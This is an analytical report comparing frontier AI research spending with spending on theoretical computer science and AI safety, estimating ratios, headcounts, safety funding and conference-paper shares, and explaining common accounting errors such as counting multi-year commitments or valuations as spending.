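The central theory budget of $398 million supports an estimated 2,250 people, at about $177,000 each. In the US, the 820 professors spend half their time on research, which makes 410 FTE. The budget also covers about 410 grant projects, which add 615 people if each supports 1.5 students or junior researchers. Private foundations might support another 50, for a US total of 1,075. Since the budget is based on equal spending in the rest of the world, it seems fair to double this number, then add 100 theorists in industry. Neither the budget nor the count includes students who live on teaching wages.

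The count of 2,250 researchers comes from the budget, so we can't use it to confirm the budget. It is at least compatible with the estimate of 1,240 authors at the theory conferences, because those conferences deal mostly with algorithms and complexity, while the 2,250 cover all the foundations of computing.

### How computing and pay widen the gap in money

On these estimates, AGI receives about 145 times as much money as theory but has only 2.2 times as many researchers. Higher pay accounts for part of the difference. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $489 million on personnel in the third quarter of 2025. The company had about 1,770 employees then, so pay and benefits came to an annual rate of about $1.1 million per person, six times the spending per theorist. This average covers all staff, and researchers may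 well earn more.

| AGI compared with theory | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 2.2 |
| Pay per AGI researcher ÷ all spending per theorist | 6.2 |
| All spending per AGI researcher ÷ pay | 10.4 |
| Total spending (product of the above, before rounding) | 145 |

Most of the difference in pay comes from shares. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel, about $1.1 billion of it in shares. At an annual rate, the total was $1.3 million per person. Without shares it was about $460,000, only 2.6 times the spending per theorist.

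The accounts also leave out much of the staff's pay in shares. Anthropic grants restricted stock units, which turn into shares only after a period of service and once the company lists. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* says that Anthropic had recorded no expense for these units by June 30, 2026, and had $23.7 billion still to recognise over an average of 2.1 years. Spread over 5,300 employees, that is about $2.1 million per person a year, which would bring average pay above $3 million. Anthropic will pay this in shares rather than cash, so its shareholders will bear the cost.

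Computing makes a bigger difference than pay. OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft and Anthropic's estimated spending on research compute total about $15 billion, or $6.8 million per researcher. After subtracting this and $1.1 million in pay, $3.5 million per researcher remains for data, computing from other suppliers, administration and any share awards above Anthropic's average. Most of that remainder is OpenAI's spending, which its accounts don't break down further.

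Smaller developers also spend much more on computing than on people. According to figures Epoch AI took from Chinese prospectuses, MiniMax spent $3 on research compute for every dollar of staff costs, and Z.ai spent $2.50. Anthropic spent about $2.60 in the first nine months of 2026, if research took 66% of its computing bill of roughly $19 billion. Anthropic is many times larger than either company, so heavy spending on computing seems to result more from how the research is done than from the size of the budget. All three ratios count sales and office staff, so the ratio to researchers' pay alone would be higher.

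The main conclusion, that the ratio of AGI to theory is far higher for money than for researchers, doesn't depend on the guess that a third of employees do research. If the share is 56%, AGI has 3.7 times as many researchers as theory. If it is as low as research's share of job openings, theory has more researchers than AGI.

Headcounts may become less informative as AI systems take over more of the work. By August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in its research departments, according to a company report summarised by Financial Express. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, but the company cautions in the report, as NDTV notes, that more code isn't necessarily better code.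 Still, some of what Anthropic now spends on computing pays for work that its researchers would otherwise have had to do.

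## Calculating the ratio and checking it

In 2025, frontier AI companies spent about 145 times as much on research as the world spent on theoretical computer science. This ratio is $57.7 billion divided by $398 million, the central estimates for the middle boundaries. Other boundaries give ratios from 0.03 to 2,500.

### The ratio for nine pairs of boundaries

The narrow and wide boundaries for AGI still lack spending estimates. The 68 smaller projects in the 2020 survey of self-described AGI projects had between 370 and 1,000 people. If we take the midpoint of 685 people and assume each costs as much as a theorist, about $177,000 a year, these projects spend $0.12 billion a year. This estimate excludes DeepMind and OpenAI, which belong to the middle boundary.

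For the wide boundary, Epoch AI says AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. This spending has grown fast, so a reasonable guess for 2025 is half that, $500 billion.

| AGI spending ÷ theory spending, 2025 | Algorithms and complexity, $0.2 billion | All foundations of computing, $0.4 billion | All academic computer science, $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described AGI projects, $0.12 billion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
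| Frontier companies' research, $57.7 billion | 290 | 145 | 14 |
| All AI investment, $500 billion | 2,500 | 1,300 | 125 |

The ratio depends far more on what counts as AGI than on what counts as theoretical computer science. Moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies the ratio by about 4,000, while moving from the left column to the right divides it by only 20. Anyone who quotes a ratio should therefore first say what they counted as AGI.

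The centre cell, 145, is the best for general use. The top row leaves out most of today's AGI development, the bottom row is mainly spending on buildings and chips, and the right-hand column counts some AI research in both the numerator and the denominator. The left-hand column is a reasonable alternative for people who use "theory" to mean just algorithms and complexity, and it only doubles the ratio.

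The 145 is itself uncertain. The central AGI total is 2.4 times the low one, and the high total is 1.5 times the central one. The theory total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Combining the worst cases gives a range of 30 to 440, but this requires both estimates to be badly wrong in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, a better rule is:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

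Here a and b are the factors by which the two estimates could be wrong. With both errors combined, the ratio could be too high by a factor of 3.1 or too low by a factor of 2.25, which gives a range of roughly 50 to 330.

A newer figure supports part of the AGI total. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. The central estimate for Anthropic in 2025 counted 60% of its computing bill and half of its other costs as research. Applying the same rule to the first half of 2026 gives $9.4 billion, which is 4% below R&D World's figure. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because Anthropic's other costs in 2026 included much larger fees to partners. Still, counting half of those costs as research now looks better supported than it did before.

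### One calculation in full

A quick version of the ratio compares OpenAI's research spending in 2025 with the NSF's fiscal 2023 budget for its Computing and Communication Foundations division. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised by TechSpot, and the NSF budgeted $200.10 million.

$19,180 million ÷ $200.10 million = 95.9, or about 96

This calculation has four faults. The table corrects them one at a time, keeping each earlier correction.

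| Correction | US theory spending, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 96 |
| Use fiscal 2025 instead of fiscal 2023 | 180 | 107 |
| Count only the NSF's grants for theory | 64 | 300 |
| Add other federal agencies and private foundations | 92 | 208 |
| Add professors' research time | 174 | 110 |

Fiscal 2023 ended 15 months before OpenAI's 2025 accounts began. By fiscal 2025 the division's budget had probably fallen to about $180 million, which raises the ratio to 107. Changing OpenAI's year instead has a much bigger effect. Its 2024 research spending of $7.81 billion, divided by the original $200.10 million, gives a ratio of only 39. OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year, according to You. At that rate, a three-month mismatch changes the ratio by 32%.

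The next correction removes the division's spending on subjects such as hardware design and software testing. This leaves about a third of the division's money and raises the ratio to 300. Adding the other American funders lowers it to 208, and adding the salaries that universities pay professors for research lowers it to 110.

The quick answer of 96 was nearly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It included hardware and software research that isn't theory, and it left out a similar amount of theory that the NSF doesn't fund.

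The corrected figure still compares one company with one country. OpenAI alone spent 48 times the estimated world total for theoretical computer science, and including the other frontier companies raises the ratio to 145.

### Ratios without computing and per researcher

OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft and Anthropic's research computing made up about 60% of the two companies' research spending. Excluding computing by removing the same share from the $57.7 billion leaves $23 billion, or 58 times the theory total. Excluding computing from the theory total would hardly change it, because theorists use so little.

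Pay is only part of the $23 billion. If about 5,000 AGI researchers each cost $1.1 million, Anthropic's average for all staff in late 2025, their pay comes to $5.5 billion, or 14 times all spending on theoretical computer science.

| What the ratio compares | AGI ÷ theory | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All research spending | 145 | How much money goes into each field in a year? |
| Research spending without computing | 58 | How much goes into people, data and other costs? |
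| AGI researchers' pay and all theory spending | 14 | How much do employers pay for research labour? |
| Number of researchers | 2.2 | How many people work on each? |
| Spending per researcher | 65 | How much does it cost to keep one researcher at work? |

Pay is the relevant figure for a university that is losing theorists to companies, and spending per researcher is the relevant figure for a government deciding whether to buy chips for its scientists. AGI gets an estimated 2.2 times as much human thought. The 145 comes from a different row and doesn't measure this.

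Another advantage of the versions without computing is that the price of chips doesn't affect them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than computing under long contracts. If it costs 50% more, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract. The extra $1.7 billion would raise the spending ratio without paying for more research.

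### Common errors and how to spot them

The largest errors come from adding long-term commitments to a year's spending. The investor Tom Tunguz counts $1.15 trillion of OpenAI commitments for 2025 to 2035. Adding all of it to the AGI total raises the ratio from 145 to about 3,000. The error is easy to spot, because OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion and no company could pay $1.15 trillion in a year.

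According to Anthropic's filings, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), only $70.7 billion of the company's $900.9 billion in commitments is due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest extends through 2045.

Dividing a commitment by the length of the contract helps, but payments usually start low and rise as suppliers deliver the machines. Tom's Hardware spread Anthropic's five largest deals over their terms and got $103 billion a year, well above the $70.7 billion due on all commitments in the coming year. Some of the money may never be spent. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027.

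A schedule of commitments can also understate spending, because it may leave out older contracts. Tunguz's rough schedule has OpenAI paying $6 billion in 2025, while press reports put its cloud bill for that year at $16 billion.

Double counting is harder to spot. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to buying Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for shares and OpenAI spends it all on those chips. News reports could accurately describe a $10 billion investment by Nvidia, $10 billion raised by OpenAI and $10 billion spent on hardware. Adding these gives $30 billion, but OpenAI has received only $10 billion worth of chips.

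The same money may be counted twice when a company both invests in an AI developer and supplies it. Anthropic, for example, planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all of which supply its chips or computing. Counting only the developer's own research costs avoids this double counting.

The price of chips can also be misleading. OpenAI agreed to buy about $90 billion worth of chips from AMD and received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. If AMD's shares were worth $200, that right would be worth $32 billion, and the chips would in effect cost OpenAI about $58 billion.

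Counting a company's valuation as spending is a different error. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and that valuation is 44 times what the company spent on research in 2025.

A rising valuation can even look like a cost in a company's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of this came from the rising value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. Adding the net loss to revenue of $33.2 billion would put Anthropic's spending at $137 billion, while adding the operating loss instead gives the true costs, about $34.5 billion. Hindustan Times reports a similar charge of $34.3 billion in 2025, almost five times that year's computing bill. A net loss far above the operating loss is a reason to check for such charges.

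Cash burn, which is also easy to mistake for spending, is the amount by which spending exceeds income, so it can fall while spending rises. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, with revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. Adding revenue to the burn suggests that OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027.

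The last common error is dividing a world total by American grants. For example, dividing the worldwide $57.7 billion by the $25 million estimated for the NSF's Algorithmic Foundations programme gives a ratio of about 2,300. Stating which countries each figure covers is enough to reveal the mismatch.

The ratio for the US alone is about 250. Without the Chinese developers, the AGI total is $56.9 billion, counting all of Google DeepMind's spending as American because a US company pays for it. American theory comes to about $224 million, if all the industrial theorists work for American companies. The ratio for the rest of the world is about 5, based on $0.8 billion for Chinese AGI research and $174 million for theory. The high estimate for China raises it to 33. The foreign theory figure is a guess, but AGI research seems to be much more concentrated in the US than theory is.

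### Does a high ratio mean that theory is neglected?

Equal spending makes little sense as a standard because proofs need very little equipment, so a ratio of 145 does not by itself show that theory is short of money. If theory received $57.7 billion a year, each of its estimated 2,250 researchers would have $25.6 million to spend. At today's cost per researcher, the money would employ about 326,000 theorists, but American and Canadian departments award perhaps 130 doctorates in theory each year.

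A better test is whether another dollar would do more good in theory than in AGI research. Suppose that each doubling of spending in a field adds the same value, a for AGI and b for theory. Another dollar is then worth an amount proportional to a ÷ (AGI spending) in one field and b ÷ (theory spending) in the other. These are equal when:

AGI spending ÷ theory spending = a ÷ b

On this model, 145 is the right ratio for someone who thinks doubling AGI research is worth 145 times as much as doubling theory research. Someone who thinks it is worth only ten times as much should want to move money towards theory, and someone who thinks faster AGI development is harmful should want less AGI research, however much theory receives. The spending ratio doesn't show which of these views is right.

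The ratio can rise even when theory funding doesn't fall. OpenAI's research spending grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, which would have raised its ratio to theory spending by the same factor if theory spending had stayed constant. Research spending by all frontier companies will probably exceed $100 billion in 2026, which would put the ratio above 250 if theory spending stays the same.

Much of the AGI money would not otherwise have gone to theory. In fiscal 2023 the NSF's computing directorate spent $344 million on AI, about five times the estimated $64 million of NSF grants for theory. The NSF doesn't need to sell products, so its spending is a rough guide to how a public funder values the two fields. Most of the difference between this ratio of 5 and the overall ratio of 145 comes from companies and investors who expect a return. If they stopped paying for AGI research, they would probably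 put their money into other businesses.

Good proposals that funders reject, or strong graduates who can't find research posts, would be better evidence that theory is neglected. The NSF's 18% funding rate for 2025 is consistent with neglect, but it covers all sciences, and the rejected proposals include weak ones. Reviewers' scores for rejected theory proposals would be more informative. If many of those proposals scored well, funders could remedy the neglect cheaply by doubling the Algorithmic Foundations programme. This would cost about $25 million a year, which frontier companies spent on research every four hours in 2025.

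## Estimating the money, people and papers devoted to AI safety

Foundations and governments spent about $0.46 billion on AI safety in 2025, slightly more than the estimated $0.4 billion that the world spent on theoretical computer science. AI companies probably spent more than that on their own safety work, but they don't publish the amount. Estimates range from $0.1 billion to almost $9 billion, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety.

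### Philanthropic grants

The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

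These commitments differ from a year's spending because the larger grants last several years. The grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that people can't trust, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If the average grant pays out half in the year of the commitment and half in the next, Coefficient Giving's grantees received about $260 million in 2025, the average of the 2024 and 2025 commitments. The same method gives about $675 million for 2026.

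Spending may lag further behind the grant when the money goes to a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving will lead. Resolution will work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It will have to hire most of its researchers first.

Other funders are much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, made over $60 million in grants in 2025, and that another funder, Macroscopic, plans to give $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in 2025, of which 86%, or about $29 million, went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That split is approximate because it is based on a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations.

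Adding up funders' grants can count some money twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some grants appear in more than one row. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants.

The OpenAI Foundation could become a very large funder. It owns a stake in OpenAI worth around $130 billion and plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). But its plans also cover jobs, community programmes and curing diseases, and even the part called "AI resilience" includes preparing for natural epidemics. In 2024 the foundation gave away only $7.6 million, including $1.95 million in two safety grants. It seems best to leave the foundation out of the safety total until it publishes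 a breakdown.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests powerful AI models before companies release them. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the 2025/26 budget is worth $89 million and the current 2026/27 budget is worth $81 million.

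In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the money. It would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180 million for one year if spent all at once.

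The institute also created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent research. Part of the fund comes from other donors, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Adding the whole fund to the institute's budget could therefore count some money twice. The fund also supports work in cryptography and computational complexity, so a safety grant could pay for research in theoretical computer science.

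| Outside funding in 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, average of two years' commitments | 260 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI grants | 29 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 89 |
| Safeguarded AI, the British research programme on verification | 22 |
| Total | 460 |

Using Coefficient Giving's full commitments for 2025 instead of the two-year average raises the total to about $550 million. Both totals leave out other governments, smaller donors and most university research. By one estimate, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together have about 60 relevant staff, who would add only $12 million at $200,000 per person.

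### Counting the people who work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 FTE worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

McAleese searched for relevant organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its research output. He calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. The technical list has 67 active organisations. The largest groups include the UK institute (50 people), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), which measures what AI systems can do without help.

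Some of these guesses were clearly wrong, some too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought his group had about 18 technical FTE, while McAleese listed 10. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people did relevant work.

A reader pointed out that McAleese had also revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the real number of technical staff might be 50% to 100% above the latest count, or 900 to 1,200. But part of the revision came from a change in method. The new model assumes that each organisation has always had its present size, so it gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the figures for early years without affecting 2025, so the undercount is probably smaller than the reader suggested.

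The UK institute's budget also suggests an undercount. McAleese lists 75 people there, including governance staff, which would put its £66 million budget at £880,000 per person. Computing and research grants may explain some of this, but the institute probably employed more than 75 people.

The most serious objection to McAleese's count is that it misses people inside AI companies. It includes 90 technical safety researchers at these companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. McAleese replied that he counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. He accepted that he might have underestimated the number of researchers at these companies and missed staff who work on safety only some of the time.

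Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a much higher figure. She asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for their safety headcounts, and they declined to provide any. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for her. It found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to the text of her column in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

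Glass.ai's 373 isn't directly comparable with McAleese's 90, because Glass.ai also counted people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they find. But it probably missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people working to reduce risks, because safety work is part of all its key teams. This is plausible, but no one can check it without the company's own count.

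The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including sales staff and lawyers. If a third of the 11,000 do research, as in the central staff estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 373 equal about 10% of the research staff. The 10% figure is the fairer comparison with capabilities research, although some of the 373 may not be researchers.

Combining the two counts gives a better total of roughly 1,370 people. McAleese's 1,100 includes about 105 technical and governance staff at the companies that Glass.ai covered, and the combined total replaces them with Glass.ai's 373. If McAleese also missed a third to a half of technical staff elsewhere, the total would be between 1,600 and 1,900. The central estimate of 1,370 is about 60% of the estimated 2,250 theorists and about 27% of the estimated 5,000 researchers at frontier companies, some of whom work on safety themselves.

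### Staff who moved into safety work in 2026

A fixed list of organisations soon becomes outdated because people change jobs. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned. In March the OpenAI Foundation announced that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would lead its AI resilience work, Observer reports.

Some of the new money is meant to speed up such moves. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people, especially staff at frontier companies, to found ambitious safety organisations.

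A mathematician who switches from number theory to alignment adds one person to the field, but a safety researcher who leaves a frontier company to start a nonprofit does not change the total. A count based on organisations may still rise if it did not include her while she was at the company.

Estimates of safety staff should count temporary transfers by time worked. If a company moves 100 engineers to security for three months after an incident, they add 25 full-time equivalents to that year's total, provided the definition of safety includes security. Counting them as 100 permanent safety staff would overstate the change fourfold.

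### Safety spending inside companies

Companies' internal safety spending is the largest unknown in the total because it could be several times larger than all outside funding, and the companies' accounts don't show it separately. OpenAI's leaked accounts have one line for research and development, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't show how much computing its safety teams use.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research by its new Superalignment team, Mint reports, but the team was gone within a year. At that rate, $2.1 billion of the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025 would have gone to safety, more than four times all outside funding. OpenAI's disclosed gift of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project was 0.04% of its 2025 research budget.

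Headcounts allow a rough estimate of spending on AI safety. Multiplying the 90 company researchers on McAleese's list by average pay of $1.1 million gives $0.1 billion. Multiplying Glass.ai's 373 people by $11.4 million, the average research spending per researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives $4.3 billion. The second figure is right only if safety researchers use as much computing as the people who train the largest models, which seems unlikely.

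For each of the 373 people, a middle estimate counts average pay plus a quarter of the average spending on everything else, though the quarter is a guess. This comes to $3.7 million per person and $1.4 billion in total. Adding outside funding brings spending on AI safety in 2025 to about $1.8 billion, four to five times the estimate for theoretical computer science.

The $57.7 billion estimated for AGI research includes company safety spending. Subtracting that spending leaves $56.3 billion, 31 times the safety total. Counting only outside funding as safety spending raises the ratio to 125.

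### The claim of 10,000 to 1

Some people claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe. The inputs that accompany this claim don't support it. They are $100 billion for AI development and between $250 million and $400 million for safety:

$100 billion ÷ $400 million = 250

$100 billion ÷ $250 million = 400

The claimed ratio is therefore 25 to 40 times too high by its own figures. A ratio of 10,000 with $100 billion as the larger figure would imply safety spending of $10 million, which is close to an estimate of $9 million for 2017, when the field was far smaller.

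The claim doesn't hold even with a wider definition of AI spending. Dividing the guess of $500 billion for all AI investment in 2025 by the $460 million of outside safety funding gives a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. This comparison favours a high ratio, because it counts data centres in AI investment but leaves companies' safety teams out of safety funding.

The inputs are reasonable if safety spending means only outside funding. But that funding will reach nearly $1 billion in 2026 if Macroscopic carries out its plan and the smaller funders stay near their 2025 level. Frontier companies will probably spend more than $100 billion on research this year, which would put the ratio above 100, not counting the companies' own safety work.

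### Safety's share of conference papers

Counting papers is a way to measure research without relying on company accounts. In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The model assigned each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four categories: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety category contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

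| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML. Adding NeurIPS will raise the number of safety papers but should change their 8.3% share little, because the share is similar at all three conferences. These conferences already had more safety papers in 2025 than the roughly 600 theory papers that STOC, FOCS and SODA accepted.

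An abstract doesn't always show whether a paper is about safety. Research on why a model invents facts, for example, could belong under safety or truthfulness. Even a low error rate matters because safety papers are rare. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety, about 530 of the 2,328 papers it labelled as safety would be mistakes.

The 2019 results show that the error rate was lower than that, at least at first. The model labelled only 0.3% of that year's papers as safety, so it can have mislabelled at most about 0.3% of the non-safety papers. The error rate could have risen since, if more authors now mention safety in abstracts about ordinary machine learning. But this would have to be very common to explain the increase in the share of papers labelled as safety from 0.3% to 8.3%.

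Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside dedicated safety organisations. The researchers searched the full texts for affiliations with, or thanks to, listed safety organisations, training programmes, funders and frontier companies. They found such a link for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. Of the 945 additional papers, 800 (85%) had no known link. The search misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, too few to change the result.

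This also suggests that McAleese's list of organisations misses a lot of part-time safety research. The earlier guesses of 5.5 authors per paper and 1.6 papers per author imply that the 744 safety papers of 2025 had about 2,560 distinct authors. If each spent a quarter of the year on safety, that would be 640 FTE, about as many as McAleese's whole technical count. The two groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the total, but many of these authors work in university groups that don't call themselves safety organisations.

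Counting conference papers misses other kinds of safety research. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which is Redwood Research's speciality, and 5 were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts instead.

### Safety's share of companies' own publications

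Another analysis covered 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind, up to 2025. A language model classified each by its title alone as being about safety, capabilities or something else. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

The fall at Anthropic may be partly due to where the analyst looked. Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment website, and a reader listed 15 items that the analysis had missed. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding these 15 would raise the share to 57%. The analyst agreed that a new version should include them.

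A more basic problem with using publications to measure a company's priorities is that frontier companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret but often publish safety research, which makes safety's share of their work look larger. A company could therefore move people from safety to capabilities without changing what it publishes. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of research on biology, weather and other sciences, which has the opposite effect of making safety's share look smaller.

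For these reasons, the publication shares are weak evidence of how companies divide their budgets. They may still be useful for tracking one company over time if its publication policy stays the same.

### How the definition changes the totals

The hardest work to classify is training models to follow instructions. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests. The same training run might teach a model to format a table correctly and to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Customers pay for the first skill, so counting the whole cost as safety spending would include a lot of ordinary product development.

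Security and product safeguards raise a similar problem. Protecting a model from theft helps the public if criminals could misuse the model, but it also protects the company's property. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons prevents harm, while one that stops a shop's chatbot from discussing politics mainly protects the shop's image.

These choices greatly affect the count of conference papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 457 are about alignment training, which includes teaching models to follow instructions. Another 783 are about safeguards, resistance to manipulated inputs, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Leaving out both groups would reduce the count to 1,088 and safety's share over the whole period from 4.2% to 2.0%.

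The effect on spending is larger. The narrow row below counts only McAleese's 90 company researchers, at $3.7 million each, and the middle row counts Glass.ai's 373. The broad row assumes that instruction-following, security and safeguards together take 15% of frontier companies' research spending, which is a guess. All three rows include the $0.46 billion of outside funding.

| What counts as company safety work | Company spending, $ billion | Total safety spending, $ billion | Other AGI research ÷ safety |
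|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research teams | 0.3 | 0.8 | 73 |
| All staff whom Glass.ai identified | 1.4 | 1.8 | 31 |
| Instruction-following, security and safeguards too | 8.7 | 9.1 | 5 |

The middle row is best for general use because it includes people whose main job is to reduce harm without counting every improvement to a product. The broad row is useful mainly as an upper limit. Someone who counts only research on controlling systems more capable than people would need a figure below the narrow row. For agent foundations, a mathematical field that studies what it means for a system to pursue goals, McAleese lists 8 active FTE. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million a year, and AGI research would receive 36,000 times as much.

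techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security in Britain's autumn Budget. The AI Security Institute gets £120 million of this, and the other £295 million pays for biosecurity and cyber defence, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect dangerous pathogens. That work could prevent a great deal of harm, some of it from people misusing AI, but most of the £295 million goes to using AI to protect people rather than to making AI systems safe.

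## Testing whether AI development is outpacing safety work

"Outpacing" can mean that capabilities research is getting a growing share of the money and people (the input test), that models are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming safe (the output test), or that models reach dangerous capabilities before their developers have the safeguards that their own policies demand (the requirements test). The evidence for 2026 slightly favours safety on the input test and is mixed on the output test. On the requirements test, OpenAI's safeguards came late for its own research, but OpenAI judged that they were in time for release.

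### Levels, shares and growth rates

People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether capabilities work is outpacing safety work. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 400 on safety, and in one year the capabilities staff grow by 30% and the safety staff by 40%. Safety grows faster in percentage terms, but capabilities adds 3,000 people and safety adds 160.

| | Start | One year later |
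|---|---|---|
| Capabilities staff | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Safety staff | 400 | 560 |
| Gap | 9,600 | 12,440 |
| Safety's share of the total | 3.8% | 4.1% |

The gap between capabilities and safety has widened by 2,840 people, but safety's share has risen. Safety's share rises whenever safety grows faster than capabilities, so comparing the growth rates adds nothing here. Growth rates are mainly useful when the two sides are in different units, which makes it impossible to calculate a share.

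The headcount gap between capabilities and safety is a poor test when the safety field is this small. To stop the gap widening, safety would have to add 3,000 people in the year, or grow by 750%. If capabilities grew by 30% a year and safety by 40%, the gap would widen for 40 years, and the two workforces would become equal after about 43, with nearly 900 million people in each. Layoffs can also narrow the gap while reducing safety's share of the workforce. If they cut the capabilities staff to 8,000 and the safety staff to 300, the gap would fall to 7,700 and safety's share to 3.6%.

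The share of AI researchers who work on safety is a suitable measure for safety work that grows with the number of models, such as testing each one before release. Some safety problems may instead need a roughly fixed amount of research, and for those the number of safety researchers matters more than their share.

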